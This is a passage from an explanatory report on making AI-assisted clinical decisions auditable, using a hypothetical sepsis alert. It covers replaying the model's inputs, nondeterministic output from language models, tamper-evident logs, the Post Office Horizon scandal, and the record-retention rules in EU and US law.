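The lactate sample was drawn at 02:10, and the result was filed in the hospital's systems at 03:40. Clinicians usually want the draw time, because they are reconstructing the course of an illness. A replay needs the filing time, so its query has to select results filed by 03:12, whatever their draw time. The database must also keep values that staff later corrected. If a nurse typed a temperature of 38.3 °C at 02:48 and changed it to 36.3 °C at 05:00, the model received 38.3 °C, and a database that overwrites the old value can't supply it.

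Filing time still only approximates when a result reached the model, because a feed can deliver the result some time after it enters the hospital's records. An input snapshot avoids this problem because the software takes it when the model reads its data.

The score of 0.68 suggests that a faster laboratory feed would have produced an alert. This is useful for investigating why there was no alert, but the score is not a reproduction of the original decision.

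Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured this effect across a whole hospital. Their model predicted which inpatients at the University of Michigan would catch *C. difficile*, a gut infection that spreads in hospitals. It ran daily on live data from July 2020 to June 2021, except on 10 days when the live pipeline failed. No clinical team saw its output. The researchers later extracted data on the same 26,864 hospital stays from the research database and reran the model on it. They also had the model's results on research data from the year before.

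The two measures were AUROC and the Brier score. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a patient who gets infected above one who doesn't (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual outcome, so lower is better.

| Data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
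| 2020–21, live | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The middle row separates the effect of the change of year from the effect of the change from research data to live data. AUROC fell by 0.011 between the first row and the last. The change of year raised it by 0.005, and the change to live data lowered it by 0.016. So the model ranked patients slightly worse in live use because of the data pipeline, even though the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and wards. By contrast, nearly all of the deterioration in the Brier score came with the change of year.

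The AUROC differences are small, the pipeline effect was not statistically significant, and the study covered only one model at one hospital. For anyone reviewing a single decision, though, differences in individual patients' scores matter more than the averages. The live and re-extracted scores had a correlation of 0.9, so a patient's two scores could easily fall on opposite sides of a threshold. In 46 stays, the two scores differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of those patients had been in the hospital through many days when the live pipeline failed to run, and the research database doesn't show such failures unless someone records them separately.

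The inputs differed more than the scores did. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the two sources at least once. Some of the causes would affect almost any hospital. A medication's start and end dates change with the treatment plan, and the flag marking a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result. Ötles and colleagues called for a way to recover the database's state at any past moment, as Netflix had built for its recommendation data. That would be a large project for a hospital. Saving each model's inputs as it runs is a much smaller project and is enough for replay.

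### Why a language model can change its answer

A simple risk model will normally return the same score when the same version is run on the saved input with the same software. A language model's output is harder to reproduce. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software then chooses. The same prompt often produces different text even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token and the text should be identical every time.

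The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078, so the computer rounds a total between them down to 1 if it is below about 1.0039 and up to 1.0078 if it is above. Adding the two small numbers first and then 1 therefore gives about 1.0078, while adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1.

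- Adding the small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is past halfway and rounds up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

With FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total here, though they can differ for other numbers.

The order changes because servers handle several users' requests together, in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a sum of four numbers on a chip with two processing units. If only one request is waiting, the chip splits the sum between the units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests are waiting, there are enough sums to keep both units busy, so each unit computes whole sums, adding a + b + c + d from left to right. The answer to one person's request can therefore depend on how many other people are using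 the server.

The difference is usually too small to matter, except when two tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The rest of the text depends on which word is chosen, so the two outputs can become very different.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, until the model gave Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The company then replaced the relevant kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on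 the chip, with "batch-invariant" ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

The experiment also helps to settle a disagreement about the cause. Thinking Machines Lab argues that Yuan and colleagues were mostly wrong to attribute the variation to the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel threads run, because the same batch run twice gives exactly the same numbers. A hospital could do little about thread timing, but if the cause is batch size, it can remove much of the variation without special software by running its own model on fixed equipment, one request at a time.

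Changing the equipment brings the variation back. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Results varied most for a model that reasons at length before answering, tested on competition mathematics problems. In BF16, the standard deviation across the 12 setups was about 9 percentage points for its accuracy and about 9,000 tokens for the length of its answers. In FP32, both fell to zero on that test, and other tests showed only slight variation. Models that answered directly varied much less, presumably because shorter texts have fewer near-ties.

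Changing only the number format can change a model's output. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on identical hardware in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different texts in the two formats, depending on the model and the test. Standard software settings for reproducibility made repeated runs identical within each format but did not make the two formats match. Companies often use the default format when they install a model, so a hospital could set up a copy for auditors with the right model and prompt and still fail to reproduce the logged text. The audit record should therefore include the number format and the chip type along with the model version.

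### What repeatable output costs

Repeatable runs are slower because the fastest order of additions depends on the batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's own speed test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, which an improved kernel cut to 42. The same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode, built on this work, for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

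Research from 2026 suggests that making a model's responses repeatable can slow the system slightly or severely. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that responses took only about 1.8% longer with specially written kernels and a fixed set of software on one family of chips. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling 11 requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. All 11 had to use the slower kernels, and the server's output fell by 56%. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels reduced output by up to 74%. These figures come from different models, chips and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

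Zhao and colleagues found a faster approach than batch-invariant kernels. Most ordinary kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, provided the batch size stays the same. Their system therefore processes each prompt separately, then pads the batch with dummy requests to keep it full. In their example, one step of text generation took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with padding. At those speeds, a 500-token summary of a patient's notes would take about 10, 44 and 16 seconds. A hospital could probably accept any of these delays for a discharge summary, but perhaps not for a tool that a doctor uses throughout the day.

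A setting labeled "deterministic" may not make results exactly repeatable. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular program. Under their strict definition, two requests to a fixed model and setup, with the same prompt and the same starting state for any random choices, must produce bit-for-bit identical numbers at every position that both reach. On one model, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison, but on another, all four had mismatches in every type of test, and in one type two of them matched in only 5 of 384 comparisons. The mismatches were in the numbers behind the text, and many would never change a word, but a hospital that needs exact replay has to test the setting on its own model.

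Their own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and it has a computer-checked proof that relies on stated assumptions about the hardware and the compiler. It is slower than the usual modes and runs on only one chip at a time. The guarantee no longer holds if the hospital changes the chip, the number format or the compiler version, and Zhao and colleagues place similar conditions on their guarantee. Exact replay years later would require keeping the old equipment or a faithful substitute.

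### How close is close enough

A reviewer often doesn't need a replay to match the original result exactly. If the sepsis model returned 0.57 and a replay returns 0.5700001, the difference doesn't warrant an investigation. The hospital should decide how much difference it will accept before it runs the replay, since afterwards it may be tempted to choose a tolerance that the result meets.

For a score with a threshold, a tolerance is safe if it is smaller than the distance between the recorded score and the threshold, because any replayed score within the tolerance then leads to the same action. At 03:12 that distance was 0.03, so a tolerance of 0.01 is safe. The same tolerance isn't safe for a patient who scored 0.595, because a replay could return 0.601, which is within the tolerance but would trigger an alert that the original score didn't.

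When the output is text, how much difference to accept between the original and the reproduction should depend on the consequences. Du and colleagues found good evidence for this when they ran a small model on coding problems in both number formats. The two versions of the code were word-for-word identical for only 26.2% of the problems, but both passed or both failed the tests for 97.6%. On school mathematics problems, however, the same model's final answer changed between right and wrong for 19% of prompts. Different wording may be harmless in one task and signal a problem in another, so a hospital has to compare the part of the output that someone acts on, such as the recommended dose or the decision to refer.

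### When another company runs the model

Most of these fixes assume that the hospital controls the model. Many hospitals will send prompts to a model hosted by a technology company. They can't choose the batch size or the chip, and they may not learn what either was. The company may also replace the model. For these reasons, a decision that relied on a hosted model may be impossible to replay.

The objection holds for exact replay of the model, but not for the rest of the decision. Suppose a hosted model labels nurses' notes "urgent" or "routine", and the hospital's policy is to page a doctor for every urgent note. If the hospital stored the word "routine", it can rerun its policy on that word and confirm that no page was due. In the formula, the stored output replaces M_w(x). This replay shows that the hospital's part of the system behaved consistently with the label the company returned,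 but not why the model produced that label.

Nakajima applies this method to whole chains of model calls. The system stores each response under a hash of the complete request, and during replay it returns the stored response instead of calling the model. His demonstration, an investment report with 103 model calls, runs offline from recorded responses and produces identical logs each time. In the default mode, a request that differs from the original triggers a fresh call to the live model, which could mix new output into an old decision unnoticed. The strict mode stops at the first difference, so it is the one to use for audits.

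If the model used tools, a replay needs their stored responses as well as the model's. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested a similar replay on ten scenarios. None made live model calls, but only 2 of 10 workloads that used tools ran to completion. The system had used the tools' live responses instead of stored ones. In a hospital, a replay that repeated a live search for the latest lactate would bring back the 0.68 problem.

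The other approach is to send the same request to the hosted model many times and report how often each answer appears. For testing models, Yuan and colleagues similarly recommend either many runs with error bars or a single run in FP32. Too few runs can miss a rare answer. In the Feynman experiment, 8 texts in 1,000 had the rarer continuation, so someone who repeated that prompt 100 times would have about a 45% chance of never seeing it. If 300 independent runs never produce the recorded answer, its probability is probably below 1%. The runs should be spread over several hours, because requests sent together may share the same server load.

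The distribution of results across reruns can show how close a decision was, which an exact replay would hide. Suppose 60% of the reruns label the note "routine" and 40% label it "urgent". A deterministic server would have returned "routine" every time. Results from hosted models can vary widely between runs. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which the best and worst results from supposedly identical runs differed by up to 70% on a task.

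But the reruns test the model the company offers today. If the model has changed since the decision, they may reveal little about the original answer, so a hospital should save the output when the decision is made and do the reruns within days of an incident.

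## Whether the record can be trusted and obtained

Every kind of replay assumes that the record is unaltered, complete, accurate when written, and obtainable by a reviewer outside the organization that holds it. In the sepsis case, an administrator might have changed the 03:12 score from 0.57 to 0.47 to make it look further from triggering an alert. A server crash might have destroyed the entry. The entry might list model 2.4 although the vendor had already installed 2.5. Or the entry might be accurate and intact on the vendor's computers, but the vendor might refuse to release it.

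Cryptography is good at exposing changes to a log and can expose some missing entries. It can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, and it can't make a company hand the log over. A hospital with a "tamper-proof" log may therefore still be unable to answer a family's questions if the entries were inaccurate or the company that holds them won't release them.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

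A hash function, which ClinGuard uses to fingerprint patient data, always gives the same fingerprint for the same data. With a good function, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that share one. A hash chain calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself together with the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, e_i)

Here *e_i* is entry number *i*, *h_i* is its fingerprint and *H* is the hash function. A toy function shows the effect. It adds the new score, in hundredths, to the previous fingerprint, squares the total and keeps the last three digits. With a starting fingerprint of 100, the 02:57 score of 0.48 gives (100 + 48)² = 21,904, so the first fingerprint is 904. The next score, 0.57, gives (904 + 57)² = 923,521, so the second fingerprint is 521.

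| Time | Original score | Original fingerprint | Score after the edit | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:57 | 0.48 | 904 | 0.48 | 904 |
| 03:12 | 0.57 | 521 | 0.47 | 401 |
| 03:27 | 0.58 | 241 | 0.58 | 681 |

Suppose the administrator changes only the middle score, to 0.47. An auditor who recalculates that entry's fingerprint gets 401, but the log contains 521. If the administrator also replaces 521 with 401, the mismatch moves to the next entry, where the auditor gets 681 and the log contains 241. This example has only 1,000 possible fingerprints, so a forger could quickly find a false entry that matches, but real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 256 bits long.

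### What the chain misses

An administrator with full access can replace 241 with 681 as well. The three entries then agree, and only someone who had kept a copy of the old 241 could detect the change. A longer chain offers little extra protection. Wu and colleagues verified a chain of 100,000 entries in 656 milliseconds, and rebuilding an unsigned chain of that length shouldn't take much longer.

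Deleting the latest entries is easier still. If the administrator deletes the 03:27 entry, the two that remain still match each other. Negi and Beshane (2026) acknowledge the same gaps in the hash-chained log of *PerceptFence*, their design for controlling what AI assistants see on a shared screen. The log detects changes to the remaining entries, but it does not prove that it is complete, that it lost nothing in a crash, or that nobody removed the latest entries.

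### Keys, witnesses and write-once storage

One remedy is to add a secret key that changes after every entry. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes how to do this on a machine that an intruder might take over. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. It uses the key to calculate an authentication code for each entry, then hashes the key and overwrites it with the result. The hash can't be reversed, so an intruder who seizes the machine at 04:00 can't recover the key from 03:12 or forge that entry. The intruder can delete the entry, but the trusted computer can recalculate every key and will detect the gap when it next receives the log.

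Schneier and Kelsey describe the limits of cryptographic protection for logs in their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. An intruder who controls the machine can make it log whatever he likes from then on. Cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one; that requires physical means such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

The scheme also needs a trusted computer. If the hospital runs both machines, a patient's family has little reason to trust either. A simpler solution is for the hospital to regularly send its latest fingerprint to an outside witness, an organization it doesn't control. Anyone can later check whether the chain still leads to that fingerprint, and the witness never receives the patients' records.

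Hourly publication would suit the sepsis case. At 04:00, the hospital would publish a fingerprint covering the 03:12 entry, about four hours before the patient deteriorated. By the time anyone had a reason to change the score, a change would be detectable. Entries made since the last publication, up to 2,000 at this hospital, could still be changed without detection.

Wu and colleagues require ClinGuard's ledger to have an outside witness, write-once storage and a read-only copy for the institution's oversight staff. The component that checks each proposed action also signs each ledger entry. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The signature stops a database administrator from replacing an entry unless he also controls the signing component. The auditor has to get the public key from outside the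 log, because a forger could put his own key there along with his own signatures.

The chain itself adds almost no delay. In ClinGuard's bench tests, the median time to add an entry was between 0.032 and 0.039 milliseconds, whether the chain held 100 entries or 100,000. With 32 clients using the system at once, the median rose to 9.1 milliseconds, still far less than the 27 seconds the language model took. The sepsis hospital would make 100,000 decisions in about two days. At the measured speed, an auditor could verify a year of them in about two minutes. These figures come from one workstation and don't include running the witness or the write-once storage.

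### Proving that one entry belongs

To check one old entry against a published fingerprint, an auditor has to work through every later entry in the chain. This is slow for a large log and may mean handling other patients' data. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, explains it with four records. The software hashes each record, hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the two results together to get a single "head".

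To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the hospital hands over record 3, the fingerprint of record 4 and the joint fingerprint of records 1 and 2. The auditor can calculate the head from these and compare it with the published one. Doubling the number of records adds only one fingerprint to the proof.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a log on this principle and tested it with 80 million events, or about four and a half years of decisions at the sepsis hospital. Proving that one event was in the log took 3 kilobytes of data, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. With such a log, a family's expert could confirm that the 03:12 entry was in the published log without reading other patients' entries.

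Their log can also prove that today's version contains everything that yesterday's did. This matters because a dishonest hospital could keep two versions of its log, one for the regulator and one for the family, each with its own valid head. The regulator and the family would discover this only if they compared the heads they were given, or if the hospital had to publish its heads. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log nobody audits isn't tamper-evident, because the operator can alter it without anyone finding out. Checking the log therefore needs to be part of someone's job at the hospital or the regulator.

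### When the action comes before the record

Suppose the score had been 0.62. The software alerts the ward and writes its record to the server's memory, and the server copies the record to disk a moment later. If the power fails before the record is copied, the nurse has seen an alert that the hospital has no record of. Waiting until the record is on disk before sending the alert prevents this but delays the alert. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that no queue or cryptographic method can remove this trade-off, and measures its size.

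His prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, lets the operator choose between a buffered mode, which responds before the record is safely on disk, and synchronized modes, which wait until the operating system reports that the write is complete. Either way, the caller gets a signed receipt showing whether the record was durable at that point. With four requests running in parallel, synchronizing raised the median delay from 0.14 milliseconds to 16 milliseconds and cut throughput from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240.

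The slower mode is fast enough for a hospital, since it could safely store a record for each of the 500 patients in about two seconds. ClinGuard's much shorter append times suggest that its ledger wasn't waiting for the disk, although the two teams used different equipment. Beshane tested a simple text-matching rule on a single computer, so a real deployment would be slower. He openly reports that he rebuilt the project after the released prototype of an earlier version failed to reproduce the published performance claims.

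In a dispute, whoever holds a receipt can demand the matching record. The prototype also numbers its records in sequence and stops if a write fails, so it never leaves a gap in the numbering that someone would have to explain.

ClinGuard is stricter, and authorizes no action if it can't write to its ledger. That is sensible for referral papers, which can wait an hour, but it would be dangerous for sepsis alerts, because a full disk could stop every alert in the hospital. The hospital's system should wait briefly for the disk, then send the alert even if the record hasn't been written, and mark the record as late.

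Receipts and chains don't reveal a decision that the software never recorded. Beshane acknowledges that an operator could suppress records before sealing them, or restore an older, valid copy of the entire log. The best check is a count from another system. The hospital's admissions data show how many patients were on the wards, and each should have four scores an hour.

### Whether this needs a distributed ledger

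An administrator with full access to a log can rewrite it. If several organizations hold copies in a distributed ledger, such as a blockchain, and must agree on each new entry, no single administrator can do so. The hospital, the vendor and the patient's insurer could end up on opposite sides of a lawsuit, so it seems unwise to let one of them keep the only authoritative copy.

Wu and colleagues reply that within one institution this would add running costs without giving a stronger guarantee than the witness, the write-once storage and the oversight copy. They accept that it becomes relevant between parties with no common administration, such as two hospitals or a hospital and an insurer.

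Even then, a simpler method may be enough. In an extension of Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, two machines each record the other's latest fingerprint in their own logs. If a hospital and its vendor did this every hour, neither could change its earlier entries without contradicting the other's log. A shared ledger would also give them one agreed order of events, which matters when two people might claim the same payment or the same nursing-home bed. Sepsis scores involve no competing claims, so the order can come from the hospital's own log.

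### Entries that were false from the start

Crosby and Wallach's guarantee does not cover false entries. A dishonest client can insert garbage, and the log will preserve it, as it will an honest mistake. Beshane's prototype accepts the model name, user identity and time from other software without checking them. If the vendor installed model 2.5 but the configuration file still listed 2.4, every entry would name the wrong model but still be correctly signed and chained.

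The hospital can reduce this risk by taking facts directly from the components involved. It can compute a fingerprint of the model file when the model loads, which is safer than trusting a typed label. It can also check other systems' records, such as the laboratory's own log, which should show that the lactate result was filed at 03:40. Finally, it can replay the decision. If model 2.4 doesn't return 0.57 when given the recorded inputs, then the inputs, the settings or the version must be wrong.

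None of this proves that the model ran. Beshane notes that proving it would require trusted hardware or cryptographic proof of the computation. Most hospitals would gain more from comparing several independent records, because a false entry in one is then likely to contradict at least one of the others.

### Who holds the evidence

The evidence about one decision is usually spread over several organizations.

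| Holder | What it may hold about the 03:12 decision |
|---|---|
| Hospital | The filing time of the lactate result, policy version 7 and its approval, what the ward screens showed |
| Software vendor | The exact model build, the code that filled in the missing lactate, known faults and recent updates |
| Model provider, if the system also calls a hosted language model | The request as it arrived, the version that answered, the settings and filters it applied |

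Piernot says the organization that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so (*Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, written with Ana Jankov, November 2026). Companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the thresholds that shaped the result.

Because no single organization controls the whole life of a language model, Ojewale and colleagues propose shared identifiers and event formats. Each firm can then keep its own part of the trail, and an investigator can join the parts later. Under this scheme, the hospital would send its decision number with every request to the vendor or model provider. Otherwise an investigator would have to match records by time, which is unreliable when 500 requests arrive together and the firms' clocks disagree.

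### The Post Office's Horizon system

The UK Post Office's Horizon scandal shows what can happen when audit data exist but the people who need them don't get them. Fujitsu supplied Horizon, the accounting system used in Post Office branches. Between 2000 and autumn 2013, the Post Office relied on Horizon data to prosecute people who worked in its branches, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Final Report Volume 1* (2025). More than 900 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, faced prosecution over shortfalls caused by Horizon's bugs, according to the BBC's *Post Office spent £132m defending itself at inquiry*.

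Fujitsu held an audit trail of the transactions. In written submissions to the inquiry, Fujitsu (2024) described how the Post Office could obtain it. The 1999 contract required Fujitsu to keep the audit trail needed for live investigations and prosecutions, but not to provide witnesses. From the end of 2002, the Post Office could submit "Audit Record Queries". Fujitsu would then extract transaction records and, on request, analyze fault logs and prepare witness statements. The contract capped the number of queries a year and the number of days Fujitsu's staff had to spend in court.

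The Post Office often didn't use its access to the audit data. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, it noted in many of the cases that nobody had obtained this data for the original prosecution.

Several Post Office witnesses told the inquiry that the contract's limits had affected their investigations. Fujitsu replies that the Post Office had agreed to those limits and could have renegotiated them at any time. The Post Office paid no charge per query, only an annual fee that would rise if it wanted a higher cap. Fujitsu has an obvious interest in shifting the blame, but both accounts could be true. A cap encourages staff to save their queries for cases that seem doubtful, and the Post Office did not doubt its own system. The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame* quotes the inquiry's chairman as writing that the Post Office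 "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

The postmasters were in a worse position because they had no contract with Fujitsu. They could get the evidence that might clear them only through the organization prosecuting them. A patient's family would have much the same problem getting evidence from a hospital's software vendor.

In its December 2019 judgment on the Horizon system, the High Court found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete branch data remotely without the postmaster's knowledge. Some of the inserted transactions could look as if the branch had made them, so even the audit data needed careful reading. A hash chain applied afterwards would have preserved those transactions as they stood, so an investigator would also have needed a record of who had remote access and when they used it. A hospital should ask for the same record from any vendor that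 can log in to its systems.

The inquiry's first volume dealt mainly with the human impact and compensation. The inquiry's conclusions about who was at fault were still to come as of its chairman's July 2026 report, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*.

### What contracts and the law can provide

The hospital has its best chance to secure the vendor's evidence before it signs the contract. It should ask for the right to export decision records in a readable format, with a deadline and no annual cap. The contract should require notice before a model changes and continued access after the contract ends. It should also require the vendor to provide someone who can explain the records, which Fujitsu did not have to do in Horizon's first years. The vendor should have to bind its own suppliers to the relevant duties, since the hospital may have no contract with the company that runs the language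 model.

EU law gives others some access to the record. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, patients can request a copy of the personal data an organization holds about them. This should include a score of 0.57, but probably not the minutes of the committee that approved version 7. Article 21 of the AI Act lets the authorities request a high-risk system's logs from its provider, to the extent that the provider controls them. The new Product Liability Directive also allows a court to order disclosure in a claim for compensation.

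A right of access can still fail in practice if nobody has used it before. A hospital could test it every few months by choosing one ordinary decision, asking each firm for its part of the record, and timing how long it takes to assemble the whole. That way, if a vendor needs six weeks to find a routine score, the hospital can find out before a family asks for one.

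## How long clinical records of AI decisions must be kept

If the hospital deleted the record of the 03:12 decision after six months, a family who asks for it six years later will get nothing, even if they have a right to see it. Whether that deletion was lawful depends on which rules apply, and several can apply at once. The same sepsis score can be a log entry under AI law, part of the patient's record under health law, and evidence in a lawsuit. The vendor's design documents belong to its device file, and the hospital's procedures for protecting patient data are privacy documentation.

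Lawmakers set each retention period for its own purpose. A regulator needs a device's design file for as long as hospitals use the device, and a doctor needs a patient's history for as long as the patient may come back. Only the AI Act's logging rules were written for automated decisions, and they don't set an exact period.

| Rule | Who is bound | What it covers | Minimum period | When the clock starts |
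|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Provider (usually the developer) | Technical and quality-system documents, declaration of conformity | 10 years | The system goes on the market or into service |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Provider | Automatic logs under its control | A period suited to the system's purpose, at least six months | Not stated; presumably when the system writes the entry |
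| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer (here, the hospital) | Automatic logs under its control | Same as Article 19 | Same as Article 19 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 10(8) | Device manufacturer | Technical documentation, declaration of conformity, certificates | 10 years, or 15 for implants | The last device goes on the market |
| US HIPAA Security Rule | Hospitals, insurers and contractors that handle patient data | Security policies, and records the rule itself requires | 6 years | Creation, or the last day in effect if later |
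| US device quality-system rules | Device manufacturer | Records of design, production and complaints | The device's lifetime as its maker defines it, at least 2 years | The maker releases the device |
| NHS Records Management Code (2021 edition) | NHS bodies in England | Health records | Adults: 8 years. Children: until the 25th birthday, or the 26th if treatment ended at 17 | Adults: end of care |
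| German Civil Code, section 630f | Doctors and hospitals | The patient's file | 10 years, unless another law sets a different period | End of treatment |

These are the main rules, without their many exceptions. The EU is revising its device rules, the US quality-system rules changed in February 2026, and the NHS updates its Code, so a hospital should check the current wording of those entries before it sets a retention schedule.

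The ten-year retention periods for manufacturers cover documents about the product, so a vendor could keep every document that Article 18 requires and still have no record of what its software did at a particular time. The rules for medical records cover individual patients, but they apply to the audit record only if the hospital counts it as part of the patient's record. Some American definitions of that record exclude derived and administrative data, so a hospital should state in writing whether the audit record is included.

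### The AI Act's six months

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that records must be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for "at least six months". Many hospitals will probably treat that minimum as the required period. Six months might suit software that schedules appointments, but it is hard to defend for software that screens babies for a condition that may cause no symptoms for years. Nobody has tested this wording on a medical device, because the duty does not yet apply to one.

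Both articles cover only the logs that the organization controls. If the vendor runs the sepsis model on its own computers and the hospital sees only the alerts, the hospital may control almost none of the logs. The hospital and the vendor might each assume that the other is keeping them, so the contract should specify who keeps them.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that most AI medical devices count as high-risk because an outside body has to assess them before sale.

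The hypothetical hospital's sepsis model might never come under these rules, because a system already on the market when the duties start is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2, 2030, which may apply to some public hospitals.

The Commission can also reduce the duties where device law already gives equal or better protection, and it must specify any such limits by August 2, 2027. It can limit Article 12, which requires logs to be generated, and Articles 18 and 19, which bind the provider, but not Article 26, which binds the hospital. A hospital could therefore still have to store logs even if the provider's duty to generate them is reduced.

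The revision of the device rules that the Commission proposed in December 2025 could change more. According to Taylor Wessing, it would make device law the main framework for medical AI, and the AI Act would apply only to a limited extent. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) adds that some software would move to a lower risk class. Software that moved to a class needing no outside assessment would no longer be high-risk by this route, so the six-month minimum would no longer apply to it.

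On December 3, 2026, the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report, says the committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both the AI Act and the device rules. It also wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament is expected to vote during its December 14–17 session, and negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states, would follow. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organizations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from independent testing, but the warning is reasonable if nothing replaces the duties that are removed.

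The treatment of machinery is a possible precedent for medical devices. The July regulation moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law. The regulation lists Article 19, on the provider's logs, among the articles those requirements must reflect, but not Article 26, on the deployer's duties. If lawmakers treated medical devices the same way, the vendor would still have to keep its logs for six months, but the hospital might not.

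### Whether HIPAA reaches decision logs

The six-year retention requirement in the Security Rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, is narrower than American hospitals often hear. The rule's text, in eCFR's *Policies and procedures and documentation requirements* (2003), covers the hospital's security policies and any action, activity or assessment that the rule itself requires the hospital to document. That includes the written procedure for controlling access to the sepsis system, but not the 0.57 score or version 7, which is a clinical policy, not a security one.

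The retention period for access logs is less clear. The Security Rule requires hospitals to record and review activity in systems that hold patient data, but it does not expressly classify the logs as documentation that must be kept for six years. Keeping them that long is the cautious choice, though hospitals could not use them to determine why no alert appeared.

The Privacy Rule has its own six-year requirement, which also covers policies and required documentation. According to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, which reproduces the requirement, the government chose six years because authorities have that long to seek civil penalties. The period therefore suits regulators checking a hospital's compliance and is unrelated to how long a patient might need to discover an injury.

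The HIPAA Privacy Rule sets no retention period for medical records, so state or other law decides, according to the US health department (HHS) in *Since the HIPAA Privacy Rule protects a decedent's health information*. A practitioner quoted in *HIPAA Records Retention* says most state retention periods are six or seven years, though some states have none. For children, *HIPAA Medical Record Retention Requirements by State*, a guide from the compliance vendor Accountable, reports that states typically require hospitals to keep records until the patient reaches adulthood and for some years after.

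Records held by a vendor are at greater risk of being lost. HHS says in *Do the HIPAA Rules require a CSP to maintain ePHI* that a contractor generally has no HIPAA duty to keep patient data after it stops providing the service. If the hospital changes its sepsis vendor, it should collect the old decision records before the contract ends.

### The Product Liability Directive

Time limits for lawsuits show how long someone might need a record, although they don't require anyone to keep one. In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will soon set the limits for claims against manufacturers. It applies to products that go on the market after December 8, 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 directive. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from December 9, but summaries such as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still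 give the old one.

The new directive expressly counts software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A patient harmed by a defective sepsis model could therefore claim compensation from its vendor. The patient would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the vendor was careless. When a product is meant to prevent harm, a court judging whether it was defective must consider whether it failed to do so. This applies to a missed sepsis alert, although a model that misses some cases isn't automatically defective, since nobody can reasonably expect it to catch them all.

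A hospital can also count as a manufacturer if it develops a product for its own use or substantially modifies someone else's and puts it into service. Retraining the model on data from the hospital's own patients might count as a substantial modification, but raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.60 probably would not if the vendor had expected customers to choose their own thresholds.

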